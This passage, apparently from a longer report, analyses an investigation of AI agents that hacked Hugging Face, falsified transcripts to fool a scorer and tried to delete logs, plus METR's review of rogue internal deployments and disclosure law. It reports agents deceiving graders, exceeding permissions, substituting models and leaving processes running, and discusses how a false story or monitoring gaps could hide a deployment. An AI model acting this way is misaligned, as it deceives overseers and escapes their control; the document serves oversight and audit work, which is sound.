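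The agents' reasoning explains why they wanted to do this. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they had read about ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any code obtained this way. A false transcript might have made the code look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the codes alone would apparently have been enough.

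At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about 50% by the looser criteria of an earlier search. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but a transcript altered to fool an automated scorer could also fool a person who reads it for another purpose.

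The agents didn't try to disguise their reasoning, even though it was in the same transcripts, and this made the tampering much easier to find. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, so an auditor can't count on agents leaving it undisguised again.

Some agents also aimed to delete earlier entries that showed how they had got the codes. They edited the log files they could reach, but this did not affect the investigators' transcripts, which came from a separate logging system. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletion up to 13 July, but they had no transcripts from the following week, when agents gained much more access to OpenAI's systems.

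The figure of 96 is a minimum. The AI model that did the search missed at least one agent that had altered its transcript, the one that had founded the message board. Skilful tampering might also leave no traces. The investigators argue that the gap between the crude tests they saw and tampering that erases its own traces is large, so they would have expected to see some cases in between. The argument is reasonable but depends on the model recognising those cases.

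OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues say that the false results appear in the transcripts they read. The two accounts came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. OpenAI may mean that no agent edited a log after it was stored, which would fit what the investigators found. Or it may have another set of logs that the agents didn't affect, in which case comparing those logs with the transcripts would give a much better count than 96.

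### Tracing messages back to their authors

The investigators also needed to know whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts, which at first it had not. By the end of their first visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the agent in only three cases, and OpenAI found it in six after a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

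This completeness test led OpenAI to invite the investigators back and give them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had chosen these with a simpler search for agents that had used the main board. The investigators learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified entries. If they had published after the second visit, they would probably have missed this finding, the most important one for anyone who relies on transcripts.

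They then repeated the test with another 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a restart had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
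| Found the agent that probably wrote a script that sent the message, but not when the script sent it | 1 |
| Did not find the agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101. The four middle rows contain seven messages, but Wijk and colleagues count six in the text, so they may have counted one message twice. The difference is too small to matter.

They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. The first figure is higher because some transcripts had gaps. If the test found the agent for 99 of 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%. For the 93 messages traced to an exact action, it runs from about 86% to 97%. The sample supports both conclusions as best estimates, but the true figures could be slightly below 95% and 90%. A separate estimate,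 based on how long the restarts lasted, is that the restarts erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity.

These percentages are shares of messages, not of agents. The board had about 63,000 messages that weren't files, or roughly 50 for each of the 1,200 agents. If another 100 agents had each sent one message and all their transcripts were missing, they would make up about 8% of all the agents but only 0.16% of the messages, and a random sample of 100 messages would probably include none of theirs. An agent that only read the board could not appear in the test.

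Two of the messages the investigators couldn't fully trace came from the same agent. A restart had erased part of its transcript and its memory, and in its later reasoning it mentioned messages in its own name that it didn't remember sending. Even an honest answer from this agent about what it had done would have been incomplete.

A program that an agent had left running sent another message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. The investigators think the agent was probably still active and the end of its transcript was missing, but the program may instead have kept running after the agent stopped. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat the end of a transcript as proof that everything the agent started has stopped.

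### Three records and who could change them

The tracing test compares two records, both of which OpenAI supplied, and Hugging Face kept a third. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

| Record | Kept by | Could agents have altered it? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | OpenAI | yes, in at least 96 cases | activity lost in restarts or cut off at the end |
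| Copy of the message board | OpenAI | possibly | messages sent elsewhere |
| Hugging Face's logs | Hugging Face | possibly, on machines the agents controlled | activity that never reached Hugging Face |

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents gained administrator access to the server that held the message board on 13 July and again on 19 July. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so agents might have been able to delete or edit messages for about a week before then. Wijk and colleagues found agents that tried to do this but none that succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents materially changed the board, but can't rule it out.

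A test in the other direction could provide better evidence. An auditor could take a random sample of messages that the transcripts show agents posting and check whether each is still on the board. The investigators built a second list of messages from the transcripts for a different purpose. It contained about 110,000 messages, while the board held a little over 70,000 messages and files. They attribute most of the difference to failed attempts to post and some to duplicates. That is probably right, but any deleted messages would also be on the transcript list and missing from the board.

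Some agents had started to sign their messages digitally. By the end of 13 July, 19 of them had published keys, and the investigators confirmed 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. A signature would reveal a later edit to a message, but not its deletion.

Hugging Face's record is more independent of OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent before it knew whose agent it was. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis.

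OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records agree on some important points. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and its records contained the address of OpenAI's server. The transcripts also fit Hugging Face's account that it cut the agents off on 13 July.

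A fuller check would match each of the 17,600 actions to a transcript. Unlike the tracing test, this could reveal agents that took part in the attack without using the main message board. Comparing totals would not help, because one command in a transcript could cause many actions at Hugging Face. The agents had also gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so they may have been able to alter its logs too. The best evidence would be logs that Hugging Face had sent to storage the agents never reached.

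Investigators also can't learn much about agents' motives from an outside log. The Decoder reports that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues used the transcripts to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while roughly 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model made these classifications and the investigators didn't check them closely, but Hugging Face could not have made them from a list of network requests.

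### Using a participant to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators could not read them all. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators also struggled to check.

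Some of the errors were ordinary but serious. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR had found similar problems with AI analysis in its earlier review of agents inside four AI companies.

The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

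Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they admit they might not have noticed if it had. One of the investigators says in a post archived by The Code that the team had no strong reason to expect the models to sabotage its work, and warns that investigations like this are likely to get harder.

How much this matters depends on the finding. When the model reports that a particular agent wrote a particular message, a person can check the transcript. The investigators also checked their estimates of when actions took place against 20 exact times from OpenAI, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Claims that something did not happen are much harder to check. The conclusion that no agent falsified its transcript on a large scale depends on the model having detected and reported any that did.

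An auditor could measure this risk by adding deliberately altered transcripts to the set, without telling the model, and counting how many it finds. If it found 45 of 50, the auditor could estimate that it misses roughly one in ten real cases of that type. A second model from another developer could also read a sample. It might share some of the first model's weaknesses, but it would have less connection with the agents under investigation.

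### Six days, seven questions and the right to redact

Critics argue that the investigation was too short, too narrow and too dependent on OpenAI to count as independent. The first visit was supposed to last two days, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine, including the order of events, the agents' reasoning and whether the agents had concealed their actions. The investigators were not to assess why training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

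Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI told them that it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the internal server then, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. These limits are sensible for a study of the Hugging Face attack, but they exclude the agents' use of message boards during training in May and the week in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems.

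The public has OpenAI's account of those events, but the investigators did not check it. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was also working with outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what the models had done. CrowdStrike's findings would be useful evidence, but OpenAI's technical report says its outside experts were retained to assist the company's lawyers, and it doesn't present CrowdStrike's conclusions separately from OpenAI's own.

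OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private version had over 100, and it removed details about the restarts. OpenAI's usual reason was to protect its intellectual property. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but had free use of OpenAI's models.

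They also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. Any auditor whose future access depends on the company's goodwill will face this pressure, and a legal right to investigate would reduce it.

The redactions seem less serious than OpenAI's control over the data. The report marks redactions, but readers may not know if a transcript is missing because OpenAI never supplied it. The tracing test was the investigators' main protection against this problem, and it exposed the gaps in the first set. It could not have exposed a missing transcript if OpenAI had also removed that agent's messages from the board. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and its willingness to supply more data counts in its favour, but an independent auditor would have copied the data itself.

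### What OpenAI promised to change

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company now requires them for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It requires them for models in its more capable Astra class whenever those models have tools.

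The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also promised more sensors on its machines, the same basic monitoring across all its research systems, decoys to catch intruders, and a way to shut down a whole type of evaluation quickly.

On 26 August, the new monitoring rule was in force, but OpenAI said it was still deploying the sensors and developing the shutdown tool. Some research had slowly resumed under the new controls, other work was waiting for upgrades, and the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

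OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this type of behaviour, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar incident.

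Monitoring the agents' reasoning should help against falsified transcripts in particular. These agents' reasoning revealed what they were doing, whereas a monitor that reads only commands and results would see only the falsified versions. However, OpenAI's published plan does not mention keeping a second record of what each machine did, in storage that neither the agents nor the research team could change. An auditor could use such a record to compare the commands in a transcript with the commands that ran, even if an agent had learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning.

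### How unusual false accounts are

Agents that falsify the transcript itself seem to be uncommon, though few companies have looked for them. In its review of training and testing, OpenAI found that the models involved had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. The 7% in the July incident can't be used as a general rate, because those agents had impossible tasks, a lot of time and a message board where they could share methods.

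False or incomplete reports about finished work require much less effort. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers tried to make agents fail, describes several agents that reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. It presents individual cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

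An agent can produce a false record without intending to deceive. The analysis agent that invented differences between two datasets may have made a mistake, just as models often give the wrong name when asked which model they are. Either way, the person who receives the report is misinformed. Suppose a company asks an agent to switch off five old agents and update the inventory, and the agent reports that it has done both. Its transcript may be wrong, so an auditor should check the schedulers and the credential store to see whether the five agents can still start.

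## METR's 2026 review of agents inside four AI companies

A few months before the July incident, METR ran a pilot review of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The review lasted from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR mainly wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such agents would be missing from any inventory that staff keep. Most unregistered agents aren't rogue, though, because the employee who set one up usually knows about it.

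### Models used before release, or never released

Outside checks on a model usually take place around its release, but companies use their best models themselves first, and a model that is never released misses any check tied to release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. It also reports that Anthropic began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it, and then gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

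Agents inside an AI company can also have access to things no customer can reach, such as training systems, security controls and the weights of other models. Some staff use versions without the usual safety filters. Testing the public product may therefore reveal little about the version staff use or what it can access.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains why METR reviewed whole companies. Testing a model can show what it is able to do and how it tends to behave, but its opportunity to cause harm also depends on the company's security. The same model might be fairly safe at a company with locked-down machines and dangerous at one with weaker security. METR designed the review to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company had released anything.

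In January 2025, METR had already argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that companies should disclose dangerous capabilities and safety policies even for models they do not release. It accepted that companies would need to keep some details secret for security.

### What agents could do, and why they might

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company which confidential details it could publish. It then wrote the public report, organising the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

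METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could use roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for could, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight.

An agent that started a rogue deployment would probably do so to finish a task, for example because it needed more computing power. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. But when tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it.

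In one case that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use GPT-3.5 for a task, but the account it was given had run out of credit. The agent reasoned that the scorer checked only the output, then found a free model online and used that instead. An inventory based on the agent's instructions would have named the wrong model. Testing OpenAI's API would not have revealed the substitution, because the agent had made it rather than OpenAI.

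The report documents 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The incidents came from published reports, companies' private disclosures and METR's own tests. They are good evidence that such behaviour occurs, but the total depends on what companies noticed and chose to share, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust. It judged that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. These conclusions are about what agents could have done. METR's summaries don't report that anyone found a rogue deployment or searched the four companies for one.

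### Recorded, monitored and read

Whether a company would notice a rogue deployment depends on how much of its agents' activity it records, how much of that record an automated monitor checks, and how much people read. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day. The company records 95,000, a monitor checks 90,000 of those, and staff read the 90 that the monitor flags, which is fewer than one task in a thousand. If somebody becomes suspicious later, they can still examine the 5,000 tasks that were recorded but not checked, but not the 5,000 that were never recorded.

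METR's executive summary does not give these shares for the four companies. The *Progress Report* says that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. According to 80,000 Hours, monitors at some companies could send suspicious activity to a person for review. METR also thought that monitoring the agents' written reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models still relied on such reasoning for hard tasks.

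Some of this evidence came from METR's own tests and some from the companies:

| Question | What METR tested or saw | What the companies supplied |
|---|---|---|
| What could agents do? | results on benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | accounts of how they used agents |
| Would agents misbehave? | cheating in METR's tests | private reports of incidents, and results of their own experiments |
| Would safeguards stop them? | experiments on the models' reasoning, and one researcher's three weeks inside Anthropic | descriptions of their monitoring and of how they built and trained the models |

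METR therefore tested internal monitoring directly at only one of the four companies and relied largely on the other three companies' descriptions of theirs. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026. That brings the number of companies whose monitoring METR has tested directly to two of the four.

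METR also had to trust the companies about which models it was testing. It could measure how capable a model was, but it had no independent copy of an unreleased model to compare it with. A customer who buys directly from a developer has the same problem.

### Keeping a false story consistent

METR's more reassuring conclusion depends on investigators being able to compare records from different sources. Suppose an agent uses an employee's account to rent a machine and start a second agent on it. The first agent might delete the command from the account's history, but the cloud provider would still have a record of the machine starting. There would also be a bill, network traffic and a record of the access key. To deceive investigators, the agent would have to change all of these records or invent an explanation that fitted them all.

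80,000 Hours lists transcripts, command histories, cloud records and credentials among the evidence that would have to be consistent with each other. Investigators could also ask the employee whether they had wanted the machine. The Decoder reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed allowing outside investigators of serious incidents to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models involved.

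METR doubted that agents could manage all this because they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do than at programming. In its tests, they sometimes gave incoherent justifications. Agents tend to do best when they can try something, get a clear result quickly and try again. They would have little chance to practise hiding from an investigation, since one failed attempt may reveal the whole operation.

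This argument is good if different people or companies control the records. It is weaker if one administrator account can edit the command history, the cloud logs and the list of access keys, because an agent that took over that account could change all three. AI companies that run their own data centres may also have no outside supplier's bill to compare with their internal records.

Four months later, OpenAI's transcripts contained crude false entries, which were consistent with METR's view of agents' abilities. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure.

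METR judged that agents couldn't hide a sizeable rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, but a small one might never prompt an investigation. The agents' lack of skill protects companies only temporarily, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

### No sign of a complete list

METR's summaries don't mention a complete list of the models and agents running at any of the four companies, or a test of such a list. METR asked for the most capable models, and each company would have had to identify which of its models those were. A company could also have been running an older model with wide permissions that the request didn't cover.

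Anthropic started using Mythos Preview internally eight days after the review period began. METR doesn't say whether it tested the model, according to 80,000 Hours, so outsiders can't tell whether the review covered what was probably Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

METR didn't strictly need a complete list, because it was asking whether agents could start a rogue deployment. A company that wants to know whether it already has one needs to test whether its list is complete. Comparing computing records with approved jobs might reveal a large deployment, but eight chips running all week would use only about 0.13% of a million chip-hours, which ordinary accounting errors could easily hide.

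### Free to publish, but dependent on access

METR had more control over its report than outside evaluators usually have. The companies had no right to approve it, whereas some earlier agreements required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had a lot of influence. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave for any reason without METR telling the public. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers would not know. The option to leave may also have given companies some leverage in discussions about what METR could publish.

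Companies could also redact or anonymise their confidential information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. It says some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected the review. It let companies withdraw without public disclosure and was selective about which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. A commenter on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

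METR's funding is less of a concern. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does use a lot of free access to the companies' models.

METR stands by its conclusions despite all this, and says the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions except where the report says so. This defence is fairly convincing for the main conclusion, which is unflattering to all four companies. The report is less useful for finding out which company has the weakest monitoring, because METR deliberately avoided that comparison. METR wants future reviews to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the reviewer and the public.

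### The planned repeat

METR tentatively planned a similar review for late 2026. As of 5 December, it does not seem to have published a second report covering several companies. Its home page and list of updates don't show one, but they don't show the first report either.

METR published a closer study of a single company, Anthropic, on 5 November. The 11-week investigation found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The study was about the pace of research, so it doesn't replace the four-company review.

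The review identifies three unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR says Anthropic supplied these codenames and uses different ones internally. Using separate codenames helps protect Anthropic's secrets, but an auditor would need the internal names to match the models to the company's logs.

The redactions were also more serious than in the pilot. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says that the public version omits some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

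### What the law requires

The State of California's SB 53 (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both cover companies' internal use of models. 80,000 Hours says that the new transparency laws cover models only once companies start selling them to the public. This is true of SB 53's most visible requirement, a public report on each new model, which a company has to publish when it "deploys" the model. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party.

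The main duties in both laws apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments they make of those risks.

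According to Delaney and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act doesn't say explicitly whether it covers purely internal use. The accompanying code of practice does cover a company's own use of a model, but applies only to companies that have signed it.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | enacted September 2025 | takes effect 1 January 2027 | applies to signatories |
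| Information about internal use | summary of risk assessments | summary of risk assessments | how the company uses the model, including to develop or check other models |
| Timing | every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | every three months, or another schedule that the state agrees to | part of the report on each model |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
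| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The effective date for New York comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

None of this amounts to an inventory. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what companies should disclose about their internal models. They suggest reporting how long agents work without human guidance, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to models doing sensitive work. A regulator could learn a lot from these figures, but even this proposal doesn't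 ask for a list of running agents. Delaney and colleagues say reports can generally focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model.

The duty to report incidents wouldn't reveal a hidden deployment either. In California the 15-day deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a company doesn't have to report a deployment it hasn't noticed. If it finds an agent deceiving it to escape monitoring, it must report this only if the behaviour happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which a small rogue deployment might not do.

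Outsiders have little power to check what companies report. California's SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk, but doesn't require it to give them access. California and New York both keep the summaries of internal risk confidential and exempt them from public records laws. The original New York bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

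Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But to prove that a statement was false, the state would need evidence from another source. An employee could provide it, and California has a process for handling whistleblower reports. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, which could help a later investigation.

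The EU has stronger powers, because the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. But if the Act doesn't cover purely internal use, the Commission may be unable to examine a model that a company never releases. New York's new office can write further rules, and MultiState notes that it may consider additional reporting requirements. The office could require each company to list its internal models and agents, but it would still need an independent source to test whether the list was complete.
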